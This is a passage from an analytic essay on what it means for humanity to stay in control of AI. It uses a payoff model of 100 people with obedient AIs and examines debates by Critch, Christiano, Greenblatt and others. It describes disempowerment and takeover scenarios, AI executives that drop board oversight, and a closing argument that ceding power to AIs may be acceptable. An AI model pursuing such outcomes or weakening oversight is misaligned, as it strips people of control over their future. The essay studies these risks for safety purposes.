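- **Goal-reaching:** people can settle on a shared goal and reliably bring it about. This is Chin and colleagues' definition applied to humanity.
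- **Reversibility:** people can stop a course of events, or turn back, once they see where it leads.

Some of the criteria can be met without the others. A market may supply more of whatever people buy without giving them any way to agree on a shared goal, such as keeping a town's last bookshop open. A parliament in which every party has a veto can block any proposal but may never pass one. If all the world's people voted to hand government permanently to an AI, they would achieve their goal but lose the power to reverse the decision.

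Reversibility takes more than a legal right to intervene. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people can step in effectively only if they notice a problem while there is still time to act and have a practical way to halt or limit it. An organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. A whole society could be in the same position if nobody could run its hospitals and power grids without AI.

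The Montreal Protocol does well on all three criteria. It was responsive because governments acted on a wish almost everyone would share, to keep the ozone layer, although few people had a direct say. It also met the goal-reaching criterion. Chin and colleagues cite the CFC ban as a working control loop at the scale of humanity: people sensed that the ozone layer was thinning, decided to ban the chemicals and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. Governments reset the goal along the way, from halving production of the main CFCs in the 1987 treaty to phasing them out in later amendments. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which made free riding less attractive. As for reversibility, substitutes let people give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators, though the ozone layer needs decades to recover.

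That success concerned one goal. Chin and colleagues distinguish between being in control of a particular goal and being in control in general, and a society may manage its refrigerants well but its labor market badly. The example also shows how blurred their scales are, because the Protocol is an agreement among states and could equally count as the work of a coordinated group or of humanity.

Chin and colleagues describe arms races as **prisoner's dilemmas**, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. The outcome is not responsive to what the two sides want, because both arm anyway. They could announce restraint as a shared goal, but could not achieve it without some way to check each other's compliance. Each government can stop its own program, but cannot end the race by doing so.

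Actual arms races sometimes escape this trap. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen by about four-fifths, partly because the Cold War ended and treaties let the United States and Russia inspect each other's forces. So people can partly regain control of an outcome after losing it, if they find a way to get each other to keep agreements. But a race may do irreversible damage before they manage this.

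Of the three criteria, the collective reading requires at least responsiveness, because humanity does not control an outcome that would be the same whatever people wanted. A promise that humanity will *stay* in control also covers later generations, so it requires reversibility too.

### Responsiveness as a matter of degree

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, can make responsiveness more precise. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use it to define collective control of an AI system. They treat the system as a function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, where *X* is an input such as a user's question, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders, and *Y* is the output. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses, and the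 stakeholders are education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions that each want a prominent mention.

Social choice theorists judge such functions by axioms, properties that a good decision procedure should have. Three of them are useful here:

- **Anonymity:** the procedure treats all stakeholders alike, whoever they are.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one available outcome to another, the procedure does not choose the other.
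- **Participation:** nobody ends up worse off for having stated their preferences.

Bachmann and colleagues apply these axioms to an AI system's development and behavior, not to what happens to society, so a chatbot could satisfy every axiom and still be one of thousands whose combined effects nobody wants. They also exclude the company that builds the system from the stakeholders, because it ultimately decides what the function will be.

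The axioms can, however, be applied to larger outcomes by letting *Y* stand for something like the level of armament or the amount of paid work. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a procedure that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, since it treats all people equally, but violates unanimity whenever everyone prefers the same available alternative. A procedure that always obeys one ruler satisfies unanimity, because the ruler wants whatever everyone wants, but it violates anonymity. Requiring both axioms therefore rules out a world that runs regardless of people's wishes and a world that belongs to one person. The arms race and the competition world violate unanimity if the outcome everyone prefers was really available.

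An AI system can pass or fail by degrees. Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system violates an axiom over many inputs, or comparing its output with what it produces when it ignores the stakeholders. A researcher studying a society cannot rerun history with people's wishes left out, so they would have to compare many decisions, periods or countries. One useful measure would be how often a feasible change that most people wanted failed to happen.

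### Does humanity have to be an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. An agent, on their account, has beliefs and preferences and can act on them. A well-organized company or court can meet these conditions, but a crowd at a bus stop does not. Humanity does not currently meet them either, because it has no procedure for forming a consistent set of beliefs and aims.

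Voting on every question would not be enough to give humanity a consistent collective view. Suppose a committee of three agrees to ban a chemical if and only if it is harmful and a substitute exists.

| | Is it harmful? | Is there a substitute? | Should it be banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

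A committee's majority views can contradict the committee's own rule even when each member's views are consistent. List and Pettit proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments, whatever the members think, if it treats all members alike and decides every question in the same way, based only on their views on that question.

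A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two factual questions and accepting the conclusion that follows. The committee would then ban the chemical even though two of its three members oppose a ban. So a group can become a more coherent agent by responding less to what its members want on a particular question. A world government might have clear goals and the means to reach them and still fail the responsiveness criterion.

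Control in the sense of responsiveness needs no single agent and comes in degrees. Elections, prices, strikes and treaties can all make outcomes depend on what people want, more in some places than in others. The gradual disempowerment thesis requires only that this dependence exists now and could become much weaker. Chin and colleagues note that some writers argue that people never had control. A skeptic might defend that view by pointing out that humanity has never acted as one agent, but this counts only against the idea of humanity as a single agent who might give up control.

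## A worked example: everyone directs an AI and nobody gets the outcome they want

In the competition world, everyone directs an obedient AI, but hardly anyone wants the outcome. A small model with fictional numbers illustrates how this can happen.

### One hundred people with obedient AIs

In a community of 100 members, each member directs one AI, which does exactly what they ask. Each chooses whether to hand all their affairs over to their AI, including their business, savings and dealings with officials. Points measure how much people like a result. Handing over gives that member 10 points but takes 0.3 points from everyone in the community, including that member, perhaps because local people lose a customer or an employer.

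Suppose *h* of the other 99 members hand over. A member who abstains gets −0.3*h*, and one who hands over gets 10 − 0.3(*h* + 1), which is 9.7 points more. So each member does better by handing over, however many others do.

| Members who hand over | Each of them gets | Each abstainer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nobody) | 0 |
| 1 | 9.7 | −0.3 |
| 50 | −5 | −15 |
| 60 | −8 | −18 |
| 66 | −9.8 | −19.8 |
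| 100 | −20 | (nobody) |

If all 100 members hand over, each earns 10 points, bears 100 costs of 0.3 and ends at −20. If nobody hands over, each ends at 0, which all 100 prefer to the −20 they get.

Honest advice does not change this. A member who asks her AI whether to hand over will hear that she will be 9.7 points better off if she does, and that everyone will end at −20 if the others reason as she does. Neither fact gives her a selfish reason to abstain, but concern for other people could. Her handover lowers the other 99 members' combined score by 29.7 points, so she would abstain if she cared about their losses a third as much as about her own.

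Every person in this community directs an AI, so the distributive reading is true. A human directs each AI that matters, and humans own everything, so the some-humans and pooled-share readings are also true. The collective reading is false because the outcome does not respond to what people together want. If each handover took only 0.05 points from everyone, universal handover would leave each member with 10 − 5 = 5 points, and everyone would be glad of it. Once the loss per person from each handover passes 0.1 points, they would all prefer that nobody hand over, but they all still do so until it passes 10 points.

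### Partial restraint and binding agreements

Suppose 40 members abstain and 60 hand over. The 60 handovers cost everyone 18 points, so the abstainers end at −18 and the others at −8. The 40 are slightly better off than if they had all handed over too, but their restraint benefits the other 60 much more.

If everyone else hands over, each member of a group of abstainers gives up 10 points but saves 0.3 points for every person in the group. Abstaining benefits the group only if 0.3 times its size is more than 10, which requires at least 34 people. With 33 abstainers each gets −20.1, and with 34 each gets −19.8. Even then, any of the 34 could leave and get −10.1, a gain of 9.7.

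The economist Thomas Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to many people in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He defined *k* as the size of the smallest group that gains by abstaining together, which is 34 in the community above. He pointed out that some situations depend on the number of abstainers and others on their share of the population. If the community had 200 members and each handover still took 0.3 points from every member, 34 abstainers would be enough. If instead the total harm from each handover stayed at 30 points, spread over all 200, it would take 67. On that assumption, a world of eight billion people would need about 2.7 billion abstainers for them to gain.

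A binding agreement solves the problem. If all 100 members agree not to hand over, and each loses 1 point to inspection and enforcement, everyone ends at −1 instead of −20. The agreement holds only if breaking it leaves a member worse off than keeping it, for example through a penalty of more than 9.7 points. Schelling gives the example of a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. The player said that if the league required helmets, all the players would wear them and nobody would mind.

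Getting people to join may be harder than getting them to comply. If only 80 members sign, the signatories end at −7, losing 6 points to the 20 outsiders' handovers and 1 to enforcement, while the outsiders end at +4. The outsiders are better off than anyone would be if all 100 signed. All 100 want an agreement, but each would most like one that binds only the others.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyzes a more detailed model with the same structure. Each of *N* competing firms decides how many of its workers to replace with AI. A firm saves *s* on each task it automates, but the laid-off workers then spend less, which reduces the firms' combined sales by *ℓ* per automated task. The firms share sales equally, so the one that automates loses only *ℓ*/*N*. It gains by automating whenever *s* is more than *ℓ*/*N*, but the firms as a group gain only if *s* is more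 than *ℓ*. With *s* = 10, *ℓ* = 30, *N* = 100 and no difficulty in integrating the AI, the firms are in the same situation as the 100 people. With three firms or fewer, each would lose at least 10 points in sales for every task it automated, so none would gain by automating.

In the full model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms may stop partway. With one set of illustrative values, firms in very competitive markets automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits. Owners and workers both lose, and no single firm can avoid the loss by foreseeing it.

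Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also compare remedies, and their results carry over to the 100 people:

- An equal grant to everyone, which is how they model a universal basic income, raises every payoff by the same amount. Handing over is still worth 9.7 points more than abstaining.
- A proportional tax on profits shrinks the advantage without removing it. At a rate of one half, handing over is still worth 4.85 points more.
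- A charge on each handover, equal to the harm it does to the other 99 people, does work. The charge is 29.7 points, so a person who hands over ends up 20 points worse off, which is what each handover costs the community as a whole.

They do not expect firms to reach the right result by bargaining. A firm gains by breaking a voluntary agreement, and rivals cannot see how much it has automated. The harm is also spread so thinly that no pair of firms has much reason to negotiate over it, and automation is hard to reverse, so punishment would come too late. They consider giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her. This would help workers get compensation from their own employer, but the lost sales also hurt other firms, which are not part of that negotiation. A tax authority has an advantage over both kinds of bargaining because it can demand payroll records.

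### One public AI, or one owner

The collective reading can also be true when no citizen directs an AI. Suppose the 100 people own no AIs and elect an assembly, which decides by majority vote what a single public AI may do. The assembly can have the AI take over any number of people's affairs, with the same gains and costs as before. Taking over everyone's affairs would leave each person at −20, so the assembly votes against it and everyone stays at 0. If the cost per person were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the assembly would vote in favor and everyone would end up at 5. The outcome depends on what the people want as a group, even though none of them can instruct the AI.

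The number of people who decide matters, even if all of them are selfish. Suppose a ruling group of *m* people keeps the 10 points from every handover. Each handover also costs the group 0.3*m* points, so the group gains whenever *m* is 33 or less. If a majority of the 100 ruled instead, they would lose more than they gained from each handover and would have a selfish reason to stop.

The extreme case is one person who owns all 100 AIs and keeps all the gains. The owner has the AIs take over everyone's affairs, earns 1,000 points, bears 30 points of the cost and ends at 970, while the other 99 people end at −30 each. Having one decision-maker removes the problem only if the harm falls on that decision-maker. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, a single firm with no competitors would not automate past the point that maximizes its profit, because all the lost sales would be its own.

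The table applies the four readings to these worlds.

| World | What each person gets | Distributive | Some-humans | Pooled-share | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone hands over** | −20 | true | true | true | false |
| **Forty abstain** | −18 for abstainers, −8 for the others | true | true | true | false |
| **Binding agreement among all 100** | −1 | true | true | true | true |
| **Assembly with one public AI** | 0 | false | false | true | true |
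| **One owner** | 970 for the owner, −30 for the others | false | true | true | false |

The pooled-share reading is true in every row because AIs own nothing in any of these worlds, whereas in the earlier assembly world they owned most of the wealth. The first and third rows have the same people, AIs and payoffs from handing over, and differ only in whether people can make an agreement that holds.

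Even if the owner were kind, the collective reading would not be true. If the owner spared the others and left everyone at 0, people would have the result they wanted, but only for as long as the owner wanted it too.

### Cohen's locked room

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar gap between individuals and groups in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a room with one locked door and one key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but the door opens only far enough to let one person out, and nobody inside can ever open it again. No one tries to leave, so each of the ten is free to go, but they are not free to go together. Cohen thought workers under capitalism were in a comparable position, because most could leave the working class individually, for example by starting a small business, but they could not all do so.

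In *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (online 2020), Ehring describes Cohen as holding that workers need not be forced to sell their labor in the distributive sense, but are forced to in the collective sense. Critics attacked both claims. George Brenkert denied that each worker is free to leave, and Cohen replied in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985) that each is free because there are more ways out than workers trying to take them.

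In *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*, John Gray (1988) objected to the collective half. He pointed out that a telephone network cannot carry all its subscribers' calls at once, yet nobody concludes that it makes them unfree as a group. If he is right, the fact that people cannot all do something at once is not enough to show that they lack a freedom worth having.

The philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, accepts Gray's example but thinks the locked room is different because it involves domination. Here, a person dominates others by having a power to interfere in their choices, when they do not control that power. Any one of the ten could imprison the other nine for good by walking out. Telephone subscribers have almost no such power over one another, since blocking anyone's call would take a great many of them calling at the same time. Schmidt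 therefore thinks the prisoners are less free as individuals than they would be if the door let everyone out in turn, and that there is no need to add a separate freedom that belongs only to the group.

This reply works for the locked room but not for the 100 people with obedient AIs. One member's handover leaves each of the others 0.3 points worse off, which is too little to give anyone much power over anyone else. In this respect the members are more like telephone subscribers than prisoners, yet they all end at −20. Subscribers lose little by being unable to call all at once, because they don't want to, whereas all 100 members would like everyone to abstain. Domination does explain what is wrong in the world with one owner, even when the owner is kind, because the other 99 depend entirely on the owner's will.

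### Whether real choices have these payoffs

The community in which everyone hands over and the one with an assembly show that neither the distributive nor the collective reading implies the other. They show this even if neither community is likely to exist.

It would be hard to show experimentally that people with obedient AIs can still fail to control the outcome collectively, because no real AI is perfectly obedient. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites studies in which safety training and shared objectives did not reliably lead groups of AI agents to behave well, but acknowledges that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The example with 100 people assumes that each AI is perfectly aligned.

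Whether real people face such a trap depends on the payoffs, which is an empirical question. Handing work to an AI may help other people rather than harm them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which people negotiated with the help of an AI adviser, coach or delegate. Those who let the AI negotiate for them seemed to gain a little, and so did the people they negotiated with. The main obstacle to delegating was that people disliked giving up control. If each handover gave everyone 0.3 points instead of taking away 0.3, universal handover would leave each member with 40 points, and the worry would be that too few people did it. The effect in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model also changes sign if laid-off workers move into better-paid jobs. They consider this possible but note that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

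The size of the harm may depend on how developers build the AI. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates an assistant helping one user in a small grid world shared with a bystander. The assistant can reduce the bystander's ability to act even though nobody intends it. How often this happened varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant designed to spare bystanders might bring the harm per person below the 0.1 points at which universal handover becomes worthwhile. These were simple simulations, however, and harms that pass through markets or elections may be harder to prevent through design.

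The best evidence here that some people face a similar trap comes from schooling. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth 60 dollars, using a procedure that made it in the parents' interest to answer truthfully. Parents were willing to pay over 60 percent more if 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20 percent did. Some parents also read about a study in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did worse on tests taken without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but barely changed what they would pay. But 57 percent of them preferred a world in which no student used AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents.

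Many parents would therefore pay for a tool that they would rather no student had. But the parents were divided, unlike the 100 people in the example, who all agree on what they want. The parents also had more reason to buy as more teenagers used AI, while handing over is always worth 9.7 points in the example. So a school that got every family to hold back would reduce the pressure on each family to buy, but agreement among the 100 doesn't reduce anyone's incentive to hand over.

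Economists usually measure a product's value by what users would pay for it or accept to give it up, taking other people's use as given. In the example, that method would value each handover at 9.7 points and miss the harm. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that includes the effects on non-users and tried it with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The usual measure showed that the platforms benefited the students, but the new one showed a net harm. Many active users would have preferred a world without the platform they used. Researchers could likewise ask what an AI assistant would be worth to a person if others kept theirs, and what it would be worth to that person if nobody had one.

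Real choices can be more or less forgiving than the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who choose repeatedly and can see what others did may find ways to cooperate that a single simultaneous choice rules out. A lakeside homeowner, for instance, decides each month how much fertilizer to use and can watch both the neighbors and the lake. But the philosopher Philip Pettit has described dilemmas in which one person who breaks ranks can do great harm to everyone who cooperates. If all but one disarm, the last can subjugate the rest, leaving them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. In the community of 100, by contrast, a single person who hands over takes only 0.3 points from each of the others. If a single AI-run army or company could dominate everyone else, an agreement that left out even one party might be worse for its members than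 no agreement at all.

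## Arguments that aligned AI keeps humanity in control, read closely

In the community of 100, the owners had obedient AIs and still got a result that none of them wanted. Several AI researchers argue that such results are less likely in the real world, and that AIs aligned with their principals would be enough, or nearly enough, to keep humanity in control. They made most of these arguments in online debates about a set of extinction stories that Andrew Critch posted in 2021 and the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Forum comments leave much unstated, so judging these arguments fairly means supplying the premises they need.

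### If the owners lose, were their AIs aligned?

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how humanity could die out without any one person or AI causing it. In the main story, companies buy software that manages staff better than managers do. Companies that don't automate lose business, so nearly all of them do. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, in what Critch calls a production web, and they work too fast for regulators to follow. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that the companies are doing harm. Even board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

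Critch told the production web story several times with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate too. Every version ends the same way because of competitive pressure to produce. Critch called this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who walks in front. If the production web works this way, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not change where it is heading.

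Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the AIs in these stories are "not aligned to the goals of their respective, individual users/owners". Christiano agreed, and asked how an aligned company could stop benefiting its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them for the owners as it had to build factories. The story gives the objection some support, because no owner chose the companies' real objectives, which are opaque and came from training that rewarded productive business practices.

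The premise is distributive, since it concerns each AI and its own owner, but Kosoy and Christiano draw a conclusion about what happens to everyone. One way to connect the two is to treat any outcome that is terrible for the owners as proof that their AIs were not aligned. "Aligned AIs do not lead to terrible outcomes" is then true by definition, but it cannot be used to predict anything, because nobody could call an AI aligned before knowing the outcome. By this standard, the AIs in the community of 100 were all misaligned, although each did what its owner asked and gave accurate advice.

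A later comment by Christiano suggests a better connection. The AIs in the production web "could do something different that would be much better for their principals", and they know this but don't care. By this standard, an AI is misaligned if it knowingly passes up an action of its own that would leave its principal much better off. The AIs in the community of 100 are not misaligned, because none of them could have done better for a selfish owner by acting alone. The argument then has real content, but it reaches only the narrower conclusion that people with aligned AIs will not suffer disasters their own AI could have spared them. Disasters that only joint action can prevent remain possible. Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically successful at bargaining, and Kosoy had allowed from the start that AIs serving different users might create a tragedy of the commons,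 in which each takes what is best for its user and together they ruin something they all need.

In the 2025 debate Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Christiano had treated a person ending up "unhappy or dead" as proof that the person's AI was misaligned. The inference can fail even for one person, because people want things that conflict. Someone may want to live a long life but also to avoid thinking about a worrying symptom, and if their AI respects the second wish, they may be content but die early. Byrnes's own example is Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have consulted any economist in the world. They would have warned him against price controls, but he did not ask, or did not listen. Byrnes saw no reason to expect that AI advisers would have changed the result.

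A defender could reply that a properly aligned AI would give more weight to what its owner would want on reflection. Byrnes pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who would have decided which of a person's wishes count most. Such an AI would be steering its owner toward better choices, so it is unclear whether the owner would be directing it. A definition of alignment that guarantees good outcomes can therefore weaken the argument's starting premise that each person directs an AI.

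Critch answered Christiano differently, by treating alignment as a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, while 1 stays 1. The analogy applies only if small errors accumulate uncorrected. Critch acknowledged that systems close enough to perfect alignment might drift toward it, but doubted that this would happen often enough to rely on.

Critch's example is an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but no board manages to arrange it. Christiano thought this executive was plainly misaligned, since it keeps the board happy with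 each decision while drifting from what the board really wants.

Another participant suggested that the disagreement depends on how much effort such checks take. If they take little, an aligned executive would have kept them, and Christiano's diagnosis is right. If a company that kept them would have gone out of business, the boards were in the same position as the 100 people, and a more loyal executive would not have helped. Critch thought that making AIs ever more loyal to their users was the wrong remedy in any case. "Turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency, Critch wrote, does not automatically make a society healthier, and AI systems also need to be transparent and fair enough to fit into the society around them. This rejects the inference from what is good for each person to what is good for everyone together, but it doesn't show that stronger individuals make a weaker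 society. Critch needs the further premise that competition will outpace bargaining to show that.

### Copying a winning strategy

In 2019, Christiano had already offered a more general reason for optimism, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people with aligned AIs could use any strategy that an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. For example, if an unaligned AI could get rich by building factories in space, so could an AI that works for people. People would therefore keep roughly the share of influence they had when the competition began.

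Christiano described several ways this might fail and gave figures for one. Suppose unaligned AI holds 1 percent of the world's resources and people hold 99 percent. The AI spends everything on gaining influence over the future, but people spend only a tenth of their resources on it because they also want to live well now. The AI then spends 1 unit to the people's 9.9, so its share of future influence is 1/10.9, or about 9 percent, which Christiano rounded to 10. People would have lost a tenth of the future, which Christiano regarded as a one-time loss.

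Whether the loss stops there depends on how much people spend. Suppose the AI's resources grow by 10 percent a year and people's by 9 percent, because people consume a tenth of their returns. If the AI started with 1 percent of all resources and people with 99 percent, the AI would own half after about 500 years. If people consumed half their returns and their wealth grew by 5 percent a year, it would take about 100 years. People who got much richer might consume a much smaller fraction of their returns, which would almost close the gap in growth rates. Christiano thought that the cost of preserving human values would be very small even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run but expected the danger to come earlier, when companies that ignore human values could quickly outcompete the rest.

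All these figures describe what people own in total. They would be the same whether the 99 percent belonged to everyone equally or one person owned 98 percent and everyone else shared the last 1 percent. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore supports the pooled-share reading, on which humans stay in control if their shares add up to enough.

Christiano's argument does not support the collective reading, because copying a winning strategy preserves people's relative positions but not the outcome they want. In the community of 100, each member can copy any strategy a neighbor uses, and each does so by handing over. They all keep their original 1 percent of the community's wealth, and they all end at −20. To support the collective reading, the argument would also need the premise that people who hold most of the influence can agree on how to use it.

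Christiano wrote that even the AI's one-time gain might not last, because a majority could claw it back, for instance by taxing savers. This remark relies on such a premise, since the safeguard is missing without a majority that agrees on a tax and a state that can collect it. If people have both, they already have some collective control, and the argument about shares is less important.

### Who "we" are

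In comments on the 2025 paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed case that aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud called his argument an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Greenblatt expects people to ask AIs what would happen under various forms of government, and he expects that if the AIs predict total human disempowerment, "we'll do something else".

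"We" could mean humanity as a whole. Then the sentence assumes the disputed claim that humanity can change course together once it has good advice. "We" could also mean each person or organization separately, and Greenblatt's explanation of who would act suggests this reading. Greenblatt argues that people who run organizations will not put an AI in charge that serves its own mission, because they would lose their own power. Shareholders, board members and governments will want to know whether a proposed change would disempower them. If things are heading for catastrophe, "people can vote to change them in almost all cases".

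Shareholders can vote to change their own company and citizens their own government, but neither vote can change the competition between companies or between governments, which is what Critch's boards complained about. So "People can vote to change them" may be true of each organization even if people cannot change what the organizations do to one another. Greenblatt noted briefly that problems requiring coordination might be an exception. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, most of the problem falls under that exception.

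Later in the discussion, Greenblatt said that the argument didn't depend on coordination. Each person's selfish pursuit of power would be enough to leave "(some) humans having most power", as long as AIs did what their principals wanted. The argument began with what "we" would do, but the word "(some)" shifts it to the some-humans reading, which would be true even if a few people directed every important AI. Greenblatt wrote that a typical person should not find this reassuring.

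Greenblatt also thought that humans could retain control through their AI representatives even if power were extremely unequal and industry had destroyed most of the biosphere. Few people would choose that future, so a writer who says that humans would still be in control there is not using the collective reading.

Another participant argued the same point with an example. Company A pays 10,000 dollars a month for one human worker and five AI workers. Company B pays the same for ten AI workers. Investors prefer B, which can lower its prices and drive A out of business, even if every AI is aligned. Greenblatt claimed that some humans would stay in control and could cheaply keep everyone else alive, but did not deny that people might soon all be out of work. Feeding all of humanity costs about 1 percent of the world's annual output today, and the percentage would fall if AI made the economy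 much larger. The other participant replied that food was a low bar and that living as comfortably as today would take close to 100 percent of present output. Growth weakens that reply, since an economy 100 times as large could provide today's standard of living with 1 percent of its output.

So Greenblatt's argument about cost holds if growth is fast enough. But it shows only what those in control could do for others, and they would decide whether to do it. The participant summed up the position as most humans losing control and some keeping it, and Greenblatt did not object. The participant then asked whether even those few would be secure. If several rulers with aligned AIs competed, one who spent nothing on ordinary people might overtake one who supported them, just as company B overtook company A.

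Greenblatt's conclusion would extend to humanity as a whole if the people who kept power answered to everyone else and could make and keep agreements with one another. Some of Greenblatt's policy proposals would help with the first condition. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) recommended requiring AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models, so that those firms could adapt the models to the interests of many different users. Such a rule would make the distributive reading more likely to be true, but Greenblatt's call for it suggests that solving alignment would not guarantee everyone an obedient AI.

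### Advice that only some people take

One participant in the debate extended the strategy-stealing assumption to answer the worry that many people might ignore their aligned advisers. If only 1 percent of people listened to good advice, those people would keep their influence over the future. Humanity's influence might shrink a hundredfold, but it would not vanish, and the people who listened could help the others do better.

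Byrnes replied that some problems do not allow for partial success. In one of his examples, rivals weaken their oversight of AI to get ahead in a race. If half of the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to stop the race, and the other half stay out because they think the idea is stupid, the race goes on. His other example was the US officials who restricted testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If half of them had asked their AIs how to allow testing and the other half how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, testing might well have stayed illegal.

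Shares of influence add up, so if 1 percent of people listen, they can keep 1 percent of the influence. A treaty may work only if nearly everyone joins. The community of 100 lies between these cases, because a large enough minority gains by abstaining, though each abstainer would still do better by leaving the group. In a race that only one party can win, the half that showed restraint might gain nothing from it.

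This objection weakens any argument of the form "most people will be sensible, so humanity will be safe". A claim about "most people" is distributive but allows exceptions, which matter little when adding up individual benefits but can matter a great deal when a single holdout can spoil the result for everyone. Byrnes applied the same point to Christiano's suggestion that aligned chief executives would see trouble coming and coordinate to avoid it. For this to work, either the shareholders of every firm would have to prefer their long-term interests to comfortable beliefs, or every executive would have to act on those interests over the shareholders' objections.

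### Owners and voters

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, accepted that AI might concentrate power but doubted that power would pass from humans altogether. The argument rests on three conditions, which Roger expected to hold without being certain of any of them:

- AIs are aligned well enough that their makers can prevent blatant lying. Roger put the chance that AIs able to replace people would scheme against their makers at perhaps 20 percent, and the chance of serious lying without such scheming at perhaps 10 percent.
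- No powerful society gives AIs strong rights, above all property rights, before it is confident that they share human values.
- No war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

Under these conditions the owners of capital remain human. They know what "their AIs" are doing and can put them to other uses. Companies run by AIs would pay most of their surplus to shareholders, as companies run by people do today. Something else would have to happen for things to go wrong for everyone, including the rich, and Roger asked the paper's supporters what that would be and how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Another commenter added that there have long been rich people who do well without contributing work or thought.

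These considerations support the some-humans and pooled-share readings, but they don't show that people who own little would be protected. Roger concedes this in referring to people without "tons of capital". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly accepts that economic power may become concentrated among a few humans, but finds the argument for economic disempowerment of humans in general unconvincing. *Extreme power concentration* also assumes that someone has solved alignment and AIs reliably do what their operators want, but warns that this gives the operators immense power and disempowers many others, possibly under states more stable and more totalitarian than any before. The optimists and the pessimists may expect nearly the same future, which counts as humans keeping control on the some-humans reading and as humanity losing control on the collective reading.

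Even the claim that companies serve their shareholders needs a qualification. One participant in the 2021 debate pointed out that companies aim to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting the people who hold them. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, making its customers dependent on it, some of whom may be shareholders, or ruining a competitor that its shareholders have also invested in. An AI that faithfully maximized the share price would do all these things, so companies may serve their shareholders' interest in dividends but not their interest in clean air. Roger could reply that the gap between shareholders' interests and what companies do is small today, and that people are still glad to buy shares.

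Roger also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. If that campaign would succeed, the outcome depends on what people together want, as the collective reading requires. This is the only part of Roger's case that supports the collective reading, and it assumes that elections still decide what the state does, that voters recognize the cause of their trouble, and that a single state can make the change. Voters would recognize the cause of mass starvation more easily than the cause of a slow loss of influence over wages or schools, and many harms in Critch's stories come with free goods that people enjoy. A single state could stop building gold statues, but a politician who promised to leave an international race would face Byrnes's problem of a treaty that only some countries join.

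### Losing power without being worse off

In a comment on the 2025 paper, Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, argued instead that humanity could lose its power gradually and peacefully without this being a bad thing. Barnett compared this to the aristocracy's loss of influence as a result of the Industrial Revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the whole economy was growing, and most other people gained. Barnett also suggested that AIs might have interests that matter morally, in which case a future where they flourish could be worth wanting for their sake.

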